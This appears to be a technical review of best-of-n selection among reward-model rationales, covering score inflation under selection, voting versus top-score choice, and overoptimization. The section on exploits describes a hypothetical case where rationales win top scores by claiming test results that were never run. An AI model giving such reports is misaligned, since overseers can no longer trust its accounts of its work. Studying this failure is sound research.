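| n | Chance of a "high" winner on an easy case | Chance of a "high" winner on a hard case | Share of "high" winners that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 34% | 80% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 81% | 72% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 97% | 70% |

With one rationale, a "high" score is good evidence that the case is easy. With 32, nearly every case has a "high" winner, so a "high" score is almost no evidence that the case is easy, and the accuracy falls to 70%, the average for all cases. The scorer's individual scores are as accurate as before, but the developer calibrated it on single rationales and the system uses it on the highest-scored of 32.

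The example also shows that selection can inflate the winner's score without making the choice worse. Over all cases, the winner is right 70% of the time for every n, as often as a rationale picked at random. But at n = 16, its average score is 0.83, which is 0.13 too high.

On the hard cases, "50% right" could mean that the rationales on each case split evenly between the two verdicts, or that they all agree on each case and are wrong on half the cases. The figures are the same either way, because the scores depend only on whether the case is easy.

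The system uses only the highest of the sixteen scores, which looks the same on easy and hard cases. Anyone who saw all sixteen could usually tell which kind of case it was, because about fourteen of the rationales score "high" on an easy case and only one or two do on a hard case.

### Measured gaps in selected responses

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real verifiers in *StartLux-Decision*. Their models answer structured questions by assigning a probability to each option. When used as a verifier, a model reads a response to a problem and gives the probability that the response is right. The 9-billion-parameter version was, if anything, too cautious about single responses, as 92% of those it scored between 80% and 90% were right. The researchers then had it score 32 responses to each problem and select the highest-scored one. Only 78% of the selected responses with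 scores in the same range were right.

The 92% and the 78% describe different mixtures of problems, so the difference between them does not mean that selection made the responses worse. An easy problem with 32 responses will usually have at least one that scores above 90%, so few easy problems are left in the range from 80% to 90%. A problem whose best response out of 32 reaches only 85% is probably hard. Selection may even have raised the share of right answers over all problems. But a user who sees "85%" beside the chosen response does not know this and will trust it too much.

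The researchers extended the test to nine verifiers: three of their own, two decision models from other developers and four chat models. The problems were mostly arithmetic, with some other reasoning tasks. They first calibrated each verifier on individual responses in the usual way. At n = 16, the selected responses were overconfident in 111 of 113 pairings of a verifier with a response-generating model. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. On five arithmetic datasets that were new to the verifiers, with n between 2 and 32, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points, so the size of the error is much less certain than its direction.

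Zhuang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, accuracy at a fixed winning score can never rise as n grows. They assume that responses to one problem are independent of each other once its easiness is fixed. They also assume that easier problems tend to receive higher scores and that, among responses with the same score, those to easier problems are right at least as often. Let F(s | θ) be the probability that one response to a problem of easiness θ scores below s. For a response with score s to win, the other n − 1 must all score below it, which happens with probability

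F(s | θ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Easy problems have a smaller F, the probability that a response scores no higher than s, because their responses tend to score higher. Each additional candidate multiplies the probability that no other candidate beats s by F, so that probability falls faster for easy problems than for hard ones. As n grows, a winning score of s becomes stronger evidence that the problem is hard, and on hard problems a smaller share of responses with that score are right. If the verifier was calibrated for single responses, the winner's score is therefore either accurate or too high.

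To check the assumption about accuracy, the researchers took responses that the 9B verifier had scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and grouped them by the average score of the other responses to the same problem. When the others scored low, 75.6% of these responses were right, compared with 93.4% when the others scored in the middle and 98.3% when they scored high. Top-score selection doesn't use the other responses' scores, so it misses this difference in reliability. The researchers say the result is consistent with their assumption but does not prove it.

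Noise in the scores, which causes the ordinary optimizer's curse, also contributes to the gap. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of difficulty. Both effects grow with n, and recalibrating with the scores of the competing rationales removed most of the combined gap.

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, found that selection can also make a score cut-off less reliable. Seven small open models produced arithmetic solutions, which were scored by simple verifiers, such as one based on token probabilities. Balaji used labelled single solutions to set a cut-off intended to keep the share of wrong solutions above it within a target. The procedure then took the highest-scored of 32 solutions to each problem and accepted it if its score was above the cut-off. Four combinations of model and verifier had a usable cut-off. In three of them, the error rate among accepted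 solutions was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target. With a target of 10%, 11% to 15% of accepted solutions would be wrong.

In a comparison by Kim and colleagues, a verifier's choices improved slightly when it had more candidates, but its confidence in those choices became much less accurate. They trained one version of the verifier to score each solution alone and other versions to score all the candidates together. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the version that scored solutions alone picked a right answer 71.6% of the time from 4 candidates and 72.5% from 64. The Brier score of its winning scores, a measure of squared error in which lower is better, worsened from 0.33 to 0.44. For the versions that scored all the candidates together, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.1%, and the Brier score stayed at about 0.30.

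### Scores that are exempt from the curse

There is one kind of score that selection cannot inflate. If each score equals the expected true value of its rationale given all the scores on the case, the winning score is right on average. In symbols, if v is the true value and w is the winning rationale,

E[v(w) | s(1), s(2), …, s(n)] = s(w).

Choosing the winner adds no information because the scores already determine which rationale wins. The winner's expected true value is therefore still its score. This holds for any n and any amount of noise, provided that the scorer's assumptions about the noise and the cases are correct.

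Zhuang and colleagues prove a more general version for verdicts that are right or wrong. The score must be calibrated given everything that determined whether the system would return that candidate, which can include more than the other scores. For example, if a system samples eight rationales and then samples eight more when none scores above 0.8, its scores would have to be calibrated with the second attempt taken into account.

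In the example with easy and hard cases, an exempt scorer would count the "high" scores on each case. It would give every rationale 0.90 if fourteen of the sixteen scores were "high", and 0.50 if only two were. The reported number would then be right whichever rationale the system picked. All sixteen rationales would tie, as they should, because nothing in the example distinguishes a good rationale from a bad one on the same case.

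This suggests a check that needs no labelled cases. If scores are exempt probabilities that a verdict is right, all rationales with the same verdict must have the same score, and the scores of the two possible verdicts must add up to 1. The scores in the code review meet neither condition.

Passing the check does not prove that the scores are exempt from the optimizer's curse. Weighted voting, another method that Kim and colleagues tried, adds up the scores for each distinct answer and divides by the total for all answers. Equal answers then share one probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Yet when they applied it to a simple verifier's scores, with four candidates for each MATH problem, the rescaled scores were less accurate than the originals, with a Brier score of 0.39 for the chosen answers instead of 0.30.

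A verifier trained on all the candidates together comes closer to the exemption, because it learns to predict correctness from the whole set, but it still falls short. With 64 candidates, the expected calibration error for the chosen answers was between 7 and 17 percentage points on the five test sets, all of which differed from Kim and colleagues' training data.

### From responses to rationales

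The gaps were all measured in systems that chose among responses or reasoning traces, usually solutions to mathematics problems, not in a reward model that chose among its own rationales. The mathematics is the same for both, but the result carries over to rationales only if they meet similar conditions.

*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest system to the one in question. Its generative reward model samples eight analyses of a pair of responses, scores each by the average log-probability of its least probable 10% of tokens, and takes the highest-scoring one as an anchor. The same model then compares the other seven with the anchor, and a majority vote among those it prefers decides the verdict. The model never shows readers the anchor's score as a probability. The main results are accuracies on four benchmarks, which cannot show whether the anchor's score was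 too high.

One condition is that cases differ in difficulty, and for reward models they clearly do. Before Qin and colleagues trained it, their 4-billion-parameter model chose the right response 85% of the time on one benchmark and 60% on another. In Yagubyan's experiment, one judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on ten of the 29 tasks, while on its least stable task every verdict appeared in fewer than half the runs. A stable verdict can still be wrong, so this shows only that the judge is more consistent on some tasks than on others.

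The scorer must also tend to give higher scores on easier cases. This seems likely for token probabilities, which should be closer to 0 or 1 when a bug is obvious. It is less likely for stated confidence if the model writes "90% sure" on almost every case. Selection would then add little to the error, because the highest of sixteen scores would be about the same as the others. The stated confidence could still be far too high, but it would be just as wrong for a single rationale.

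Finally, among rationales with equal scores, those on easier-looking cases must be right more often. This could fail where oversight matters most. If the reward model always misses a certain kind of bug, all sixteen rationales will miss it and get high scores, so the case will look easy. High scores for the other candidates were a good sign in the arithmetic experiments, but here they would reflect the same mistake. Even a score that took all sixteen into account would be wrong unless the labelled cases used to calibrate it included such bugs.

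"Right" also means something less definite for a preference between two essays than for an arithmetic answer, because the preference label may be the view of a few annotators who disagreed. If people would endorse a verdict only 70% of the time, a score of 0.96 is too high for any rationale supporting it, however well argued.

A developer can measure the gap for a particular reward model by sampling sixteen rationales for each case in a labelled set. The developer picks one rationale per case at random, keeps those that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and calculates the share whose verdicts were right. The developer then does the same with the highest-scored rationale for each case. If the shares are 88% for the random rationales and 75% for the highest-scored ones, a verdict with a score in that range is 13 percentage points less likely to be right when its rationale was chosen for having the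 highest score than when it was picked at random.

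## Does choosing one rationale give better verdicts than voting?

The top-scoring rationale can be better than one picked at random even though its score overestimates its quality. But a developer who has generated sixteen rationales could also take a vote among their verdicts, so choosing one is worthwhile only if it gives correct verdicts more often than voting does.

Voting favors the verdict that the reward model produces most often for a case, so it improves accuracy when that verdict is right and reduces it when that verdict is wrong. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each rationale independently has a 60% chance of reaching the right one. The majority of 15 rationales is then right 79% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 21% of the time.

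Top-score selection ignores how many rationales reach each verdict. It can pick a right verdict that only a few rationales reach, but it can also pick a wrong one that fifteen of the sixteen contradict. Which happens more often depends on the scorer.

### DeepSeek-GRM with 32 rationales

The most direct comparison uses DeepSeek-GRM-27B. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 rationales per case, ranked them with a separately trained scorer called the meta reward model, and varied how many they kept. The table gives the average accuracy at picking the best response across several public benchmarks.

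| Method | Rationales sampled | Rationales kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled rationale | 1 | 1 | 67.9% |
| Greedy decoding (always the most probable token) | 1 | 1 | 69.9% |
| Vote among all | 32 | 32 | 71.0% |
| Top-score selection | 32 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Filter, then vote | 32 | 8 | 72.7% |
| Filter, then vote | 32 | 16 | 72.8% |

Choosing one rationale scored half a point higher than a vote among all 32, which is too little to rank the two methods. Filtering out the worst rationales before voting did better than either. Dropping the worst half added 1.8 points to the vote, dropping another eight made almost no difference, and keeping only the top-scoring rationale lost 1.3 of those points. This suggests that the scorer is better at detecting bad rationales than at identifying the best one.

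Ties may explain part of that loss. They are more common in a single rationale's ratings than in totals, and the test in effect breaks them at random. However, Liu and colleagues trained the meta reward model to treat a tie for first place as an error, so it should seldom choose a rationale with such a tie.

The scorer improved accuracy more than the extra samples did. Keeping the four highest-scoring of eight rationales gave 72.0% accuracy, one point higher than an unfiltered vote among 32. Greedy decoding reached 69.9% with a single rationale, only 1.6 points below top-score selection, which used 32.

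None of this shows that a reward model can choose well using its own scores. The paper's closest evidence comes from a comparison judge built on the same base model. A single verdict from this judge was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote among eight was right 67.6% of the time. Weighting the votes by the judge's own token probabilities raised this slightly, to 68.1%, but that test did not use the scores to select one rationale.

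### One solution out of 128

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* that choosing one solution could do much worse than voting. Their models solved problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. For each problem, the researchers compared choosing the top-scored of 128 solutions with dropping the lower-scored half and taking a score-weighted vote among the rest.

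They tried six scorers this way. Their own is a small trained addition to the solving model that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether the solution is right. Another, DeepConf, uses only the token probabilities the model assigned while writing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and exam | One solution | Plain vote | DeepConf, top score | DeepConf, filtered vote | Trained scorer, top score | Trained scorer, filtered vote |
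|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 60.3 | 75.4 | 65.0 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 46.7 | 66.5 | 43.1 | 66.8 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2024 | 51.8 | 66.7 | 53.9 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 70.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2025 | 36.4 | 41.8 | 38.9 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 49.6 |

Zhuang and colleagues report that top-score selection trails voting by more than 10 points on average. But the average across all 24 combinations of scorer, model and exam is 9.9 points, and the results range from 23.7 points behind voting to half a point ahead.

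The DeepConf columns matter most for self-scoring because the same scores helped or hurt depending on how the system used them. Using the scores as weights in a filtered vote never did worse than a plain vote, but choosing a solution by score alone did worse every time, and once did worse than picking a solution at random. Weighting votes by a score much like P(True) also matched or beat the plain vote in six settings, by up to 4.2 points.

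Most of the trained scorer's benefit also came from weighting. On the 2024 exam with Qwen3-4B, a plain vote solved 75.4% of the problems. Weighting all 128 votes by score raised this to 82.1%, and dropping the lower-scoring half before the weighted vote added another 1.2 points.

The authors attribute the shortfall to the "brittleness" of relying on the single highest score. One badly overrated solution can decide the result, and with 128 candidates there are many chances for one to appear. A wrong answer can win a vote only if many solutions reach it.

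They also found that their scorer could favour short solutions when the system discards candidates before they are finished. During training, the target score for a right solution rises steadily from 0.5 at the first token to 1 at the last:

target after t tokens = 0.5 + 0.5 × t / (length of the solution).

After 1,500 tokens, a correct solution of 3,000 tokens has a target of 0.75, while a correct one of 6,000 tokens has a target of 0.625. If the system compares them then, the shorter one looks better even though both are correct. This explains why early discarding often left shorter solutions, but not why ordinary top-score selection fell short, because that method compares finished solutions, and by then both targets have reached 1.

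These results probably overstate how well voting would do in a reward model. Wrong answers to a competition problem tend to scatter over many numbers, so the right answer can win a vote with 30% of the solutions. When there are only two verdicts, all the wrong rationales support the same one, and the right verdict needs more than half of the votes. This may be one reason choosing and plain voting performed so similarly in DeepSeek-GRM.

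### When the right verdict is in the minority

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, separates the problems that voting can be expected to get right from those it usually gets wrong. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines four numbers to reach a target.

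Korman's scorer is a second model that takes the problem and the proposed answer and computes how probable the written reasoning is given both. Korman trained it on right solutions, with an added term that makes the reasoning in wrong solutions less probable. The comparison covers only problems with both right and wrong solutions, since the choice makes no difference on other problems.

| Problems | Number | Random pick | Majority vote | Top score |
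|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right solutions in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Countdown, right solutions in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, right solutions in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| GSM8K, right solutions in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |

On Countdown, choosing one rationale scored 96.9% overall, against 75.3% for voting. But a Countdown answer is an arithmetic expression that anyone can check by working it out, and few verdicts about essays or code changes are as easy to check.

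GSM8K is a harder test for the scorer. Compared with voting, choosing gained about 27 problems where most solutions were wrong and lost about 23 where most were right. Choosing scored 76.5% overall and voting scored 75.4%, which is too close to show which method is better.

The solving model's own confidence was a poor substitute. On GSM8K, the solution the model rated most probable was correct 63.1% of the time, about the same as a randomly picked one (63.8%). On Countdown, choosing by confidence was only as accurate as voting.

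Scores have another advantage when a system can sample only a few solutions. The system can stop as soon as one solution scores above a cut-off, while a vote needs several solutions to produce a meaningful majority. With an average of two solutions per GSM8K problem, stopping by score gave the right answer 74.7% of the time, and stopping by vote margin did so 69.4% of the time. With an average of four, the gap shrank to 0.6 percentage points.

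### When writing a rationale does not help

Sampling more rationales is worthwhile only if writing them improves the verdict. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* reports a test in which writing them lowered accuracy. A reward model had to distinguish corrected video captions from their faulty drafts in five categories, such as motion and camera work. It was right 89.8% of the time on average when it judged directly, but 79.6% when it wrote a critique first. Averaging over five critiques raised accuracy only to 81.3%.

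The researchers had trained the model to give direct yes-or-no answers and to write critiques as separate tasks, so combining them may have been unfamiliar. Writing the critique after the verdict did no harm. Still, the test shows why a developer should include a direct verdict in the comparison, since a vote cannot correct the errors if the critiques push many verdicts in the same wrong direction.

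The study also considers how to use a fixed budget to improve a caption. It counts each caption, critique or revision as one unit. With nine units, a system could write nine captions and keep the one the reward model scores highest. It could instead write one caption and eight independent revisions, or one caption and four critiques with a revision for each.

The last option produces the fewest candidates, but the reward model scores each critique by the caption it produces rather than by how convincing it sounds. A code-review system could do something similar by running the test a rationale suggests. The researchers found that extra sampling improved captions without further human supervision.

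### What a high score responds to

A scorer is useful for choosing only if it responds to the quality of the reasoning. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether scores based on token probabilities do. Three small models wrote ten solutions to each problem in five sets of mathematics and logic problems. One solution per problem was then chosen by its average log-probability or by one of two measures of how concentrated the model's predictions were.

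Kim and Kim disrupted the links between the steps of each solution while keeping the individual sentences readable. They hid the earlier steps from the model as it scored each new one, and in a harsher version they also hid the problem. They also shuffled the sentences, and used a much smaller scoring model that can judge fluent wording but struggles with long arguments. If the scores measured reasoning, the choices should have become much worse.

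| Change before scoring | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 32.0% | 32.4% |
| Earlier steps hidden | 50.0% | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Earlier steps and problem hidden | 49.4% | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Sentences shuffled | 50.1% | 30.1% | 34.6% |
| Much smaller scorer | 46.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Most of the averages fell by less than four points, and Phi's choices improved when the sentences were in random order. Kim and Kim conclude that these scores mainly reflect fluency and familiar answer formats.

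Some results differ from the averages. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.5% with the earlier steps hidden, and to 42.9% with the problem hidden too. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 46.2% to 39.4% and then to 36.4%. In these settings, the scores depended at least partly on the links between steps.

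Kim and Kim ran two further tests, both only with Qwen on MATH-500. Paraphrasing each step changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and cutting off much of each solution had little effect. These results are weaker evidence than they seem because the chosen solution was right about 95% of the time. If nearly all ten candidates are right, even a useless score will usually pick a right one.

The effect sizes are also uncertain because the paper's text and tables disagree. The text gives a drop of 6.9 points for Phi with the earlier steps hidden, but the table shows 0.2. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K is about 36% in one table and 96% in another. The paper proposes subtracting half of the score obtained with the steps and problem hidden, so that the remainder reflects the reasoning. The text reports a small gain from this, but the table shows slightly lower accuracy on all five problem sets.

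The results therefore support distrusting token probabilities as a measure of reasoning more strongly than they support any particular effect size. They do not apply directly to scorers trained on labelled rationales, which can learn from examples of fluent but wrong arguments.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Training a scorer on labelled verdicts creates a different problem, because careless rationales can reach the right verdict by luck. Suppose a reward model writes 600 careful rationales, of which 95% reach the right verdict, and 400 careless ones, of which 50% do. Then 200 of the 770 right verdicts, or 26%, come from careless rationales. All 770 rationales count as good examples when a scorer is trained only to predict right verdicts.

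Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, describe the same problem in the training of generative reward models. Their remedy uses a limited number of critiques written by people. From these, a helper model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair of responses should cover. It then checks each point in the reward model's critique and combines the results:

critique score = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × wrong).

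A critique scores 6/8, or 0.75, if it gets three points right and misses two. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of missing it, the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is right.

In a test with the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, 17.1% of correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% when Li and colleagues removed the bonus. GPT-5.5 checked the critiques and counted one as unreliable if it agreed with no more than half of the human critique's core argument. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for a reward model that Li and colleagues trained on verdicts alone.

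In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues measured how training on verdicts alone affects a model's reasons. They split human explanations into separate points and calculated the share that a model's reasons matched, allowing each reason to match only one point. The best of 19 leading models matched only about 40%. This measure also does not count good reasons that the annotators missed.

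Training on verdicts alone reduced the match rate from 25.1% to 21.1% on the main test set, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. It also raised the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%. When the reward depended on both the verdict and the reasons, the match rate on the main set rose to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

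Better reasons again came with better verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, training on both reasons and verdicts raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a larger one. But rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

Both papers trained the model that writes the rationales, not a scorer that chooses among them. Their lesson still applies fairly directly to scorers, especially when a person will read the result. If the scorer picks only the top-scoring rationale, the reader may see only a bad argument for a right verdict.

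### Which rule to use

A developer can settle the choice between the rules with labelled cases. The same samples and scores serve for all of them, so the comparison needs no extra model calls. Only cases on which the rationales disagree matter. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and the majority is wrong on a share w of these cases. Top-score selection rescues a share r of the cases with a wrong majority and spoils a share d of those with a right one. Choosing then gives more right verdicts than voting if

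w × r > (1 − w) × d.

A scorer with the rates that Korman measured on GSM8K would correct the verdict in 38.3% of the disputed cases where the majority was wrong, and introduce an error in 7.3% of those where the majority was right. Choosing one rationale would then give more correct verdicts than voting if the majority was wrong on more than 16% of the disputed cases.

Filtering rationales before a vote is the best starting point when a trained scorer is available. It gave the highest accuracy in DeepSeek-GRM, and in *One-Token Verification* it beat top-score selection in 23 of 24 comparisons. Keeping half the rationales is a reasonable first setting. For the vote to be correct, the filter has to raise the share of correct verdicts above half, as it would in the code review if the bug is real.

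Without a trained scorer, voting is safer than choosing the rationale in which the model is most confident. Token probabilities can be used to weight the votes if this improves the results on labelled cases, but there is strong evidence against using them to choose a single rationale, at least for mathematics.

Choosing one rationale makes most sense when the right verdict is often in the minority and the scorer can check the claim. Bug-finding may be such a task, since most rationales may miss a fault. If one rationale in sixteen names an input that crashes the function, the system should run the function on that input, regardless of the other fifteen verdicts.

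## When does sampling more rationales make the choice worse?

The winning score overstates the rationale's true value by more as n grows. But if the scoring errors are independent and normal, the winner's true value also keeps rising on average, though more and more slowly. In that case, sampling more rationales uses more compute but doesn't harm a developer who uses the scores only to choose a rationale, not to estimate its value.

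Overoptimization is a different problem, in which selection is so strong that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. This can happen only if some of the highest-scoring rationales are worse than those that score slightly lower.

### One exploit in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a model's rationales exploit a flaw in the scorer. In a code review, for example, the scorer might give its highest score to any rationale that cites test results, even if the tests were never run. The chance that a pool of n rationales contains at least one exploit is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 15% at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256.

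Suppose that 1% of rationales are exploits, which always outscore ordinary rationales but have a true value of 0.30. The other 99% follow the earlier noise model, with an average true value of 0.70.

| n | Chance of an exploit in the pool | Winner's true value, no exploits possible | Winner's true value, 1% exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.700 | 0.696 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.723 | 0.706 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.739 | 0.674 |
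| 64 | 47% | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.763 | 0.335 |

With exploits, the true value of the chosen rationale peaks when three or four are sampled. By n = 16 it is lower than that of a rationale picked at random. The winning score keeps rising, so to a developer who watched only the scores, the choices would appear to improve steadily. Testing single rationales would do little to reveal the problem, because at n = 1 the exploits lower the average true value by only 0.004.

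The decline depends on exploits being rare within each case. If the flaw instead affected every rationale in 1% of cases and none in the rest, a single rationale would already be as bad as the best of 256 in those cases, so sampling more would do no further harm.

### Only the top of the ranking matters

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general condition for decline. Imagine ranking every rationale the model could write for a case by score, and let u be a rationale's position, so that u = 0.99 means that 99% score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true value at that position. Then

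average true value of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's position. At n = 64, about half of winners come from the top 1% of the ranking. Gui and colleagues prove that if Q rises throughout the ranking, the winner's true value never falls as n grows, so a decline can occur only if Q falls somewhere. Because only positions matter, rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot cause or prevent a decline.

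A developer who finds no decline at n = 16 has learned very little about whether one occurs at n = 1,000. By the same formula, a flaw in the top 0.1% of the ranking can change the winner's average true value by at most 1.6% of its possible range at n = 16, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000.

Whether Q falls depends on the scorer's errors. Gui and colleagues worked out the limit for several kinds of error, assuming true values are bounded above and below.

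| Scorer's errors | Winner's true value as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible value |
| Laplace (large errors more common than under a normal distribution) | Rises to a plateau below the best value |
| Heavy-tailed (very large errors much more common) | Eventually returns to the unselected average |
| Normal, but largest for bad rationales | Can fall below the unselected average |

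Whether an extreme score is evidence of quality depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose good rationales are worth 1 and bad ones 0. A score of 10 requires an error of 9 on a good rationale or 10 on a bad one. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the rationale is almost certainly good. If the probability density instead falls with the cube of the error's size, an error of 9 is only 1.4 times as likely. At a score of 100, the ratio is 1.03, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

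Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can therefore cancel the benefit of selection, but they do not make the choice from a very large pool worse than a random pick. That happens only if the errors favour bad rationales, as the exploits do, or vary more among bad rationales than among good ones. A scorer with such errors can still do well on ordinary tests. In one of the simulations where unequal errors caused a decline, the scorer's rank accuracy was 83%.

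It is unclear how often real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, reinforcement learning can reach arbitrarily high reward without any gain in true quality. But when they measured the tails of existing reward models, the results were consistent with light-tailed errors.

### When wrong verdicts have more variable scores

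For verdicts that are right or wrong, top-score selection succeeds if the best-scored right rationale beats the best-scored wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse selection as a contest between these two maximums. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the higher mean tends to win when n is small, and the group with the larger standard deviation wins when n is large. Selection therefore helps at first and later does harm if right rationales have the higher mean but wrong ones vary more. The wrong group catches up at roughly

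n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose right rationales score 0.80 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and wrong ones score 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The crossover is then at about n = 23, but it moves to about 260 if the standard deviation for wrong rationales is 0.08 instead. A developer would need very precise estimates to set n this way, and Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the exact best n.

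They also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right responses, and stops sampling if the other is about to overtake it. In a reward model with two possible verdicts, the verdicts already divide the scores into two groups, but which group is right is unknown. The rule would assume that the group with the higher mean score is right, so it would fail on any case where the scorer gives the wrong verdict's rationales a higher average score.

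This analysis also implies that a very large n makes the system more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. In each case, the system will settle on whichever verdict has more of the extreme high scores, so its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which that verdict is right.

### The limit that false acceptances set

More sampling can also stop helping without doing harm. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a limit for systems that accept or reject each candidate and return one of the accepted ones at random. Let a be the probability that a candidate is both right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. If the candidates for a case are independent,

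P(returned candidate is right) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are right, which does not change with more sampling. The second is the chance that the system accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as n grows.

Suppose a code change has a subtle bug that each rationale has a 5% chance of finding. The scorer accepts 90% of the rationales that find it and 10% of those that miss it. Then a = 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and s = 0.045 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14, so the limit is 0.045 / 0.14, or 32%.

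| n | Chance that some rationale finds the bug | Chance that the system returns one that does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 15% |
| 16 | 56% | 29% |
| 64 | 96% | 32% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 32% |

At n = 64, the pool almost always contains a rationale that finds the bug, yet two times in three the system returns one that missed it. Reducing false acceptances from 10% to 1% would raise the limit on accuracy to 83%. The rate at which the scorer accepts wrong rationales matters more here than the rate at which it accepts right ones, because wrong rationales outnumber right ones 19 to 1.

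Top-score selection has a similar limit, set by the share of right rationales at the very top of the ranking, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted rationales. Iyengar compared the two approaches using published scores from Weaver, a system that combines many verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing the highest combined score gave a right answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting with language-model judges. On the science questions of GPQA, choosing the highest score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

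Adding more judges does not reliably reduce false acceptances, because judges share mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Iyengar's method therefore estimates acceptance rates from a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 candidates per task.

### Measuring the strength of selection

Researchers often plot quality against the selected output's distance from the unselected model instead of against n. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection changes the probabilities of different outputs. For best-of-n selection it is

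log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. The formula follows from the winner's position in the ranking: the density is n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of its logarithm is log n − (n − 1)/n. The unit is the nat. The distance is 0 for n = 1, 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 4.5 for n = 256.

In a post on Goodhart's law (a measure stops being good once it becomes a target), OpenAI describes this distance as the amount of optimization applied. Accepting only outputs with a property that a fraction p of them have gives a distance of −log p. Choosing the best of sixteen rationales therefore changes the output about as much as accepting only rationales with a property that 16% of them have. Reaching a distance of 10 nats requires choosing the best of about 60,000 samples.

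The formula for this distance does not depend on how good the scorer is. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that the formula in general gives only an upper bound. If the scorer gives many rationales the same top score and the system picks among them at random, selection changes the output less than the formula suggests.

### The 2022 overoptimization curve

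Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to carefully measure the decline. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose one of n responses, and the gold model scored its choice.

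The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL distance, it followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

measured from the unselected average. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions in an experiment with n up to 60,000.

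Under this curve, the gold score in best-of-n selection declines slowly past its peak as n grows. If the peak is at d = 2, the distance there is 4 nats, or about 150 samples. The gold score returns to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under strong selection. More training data also helped.

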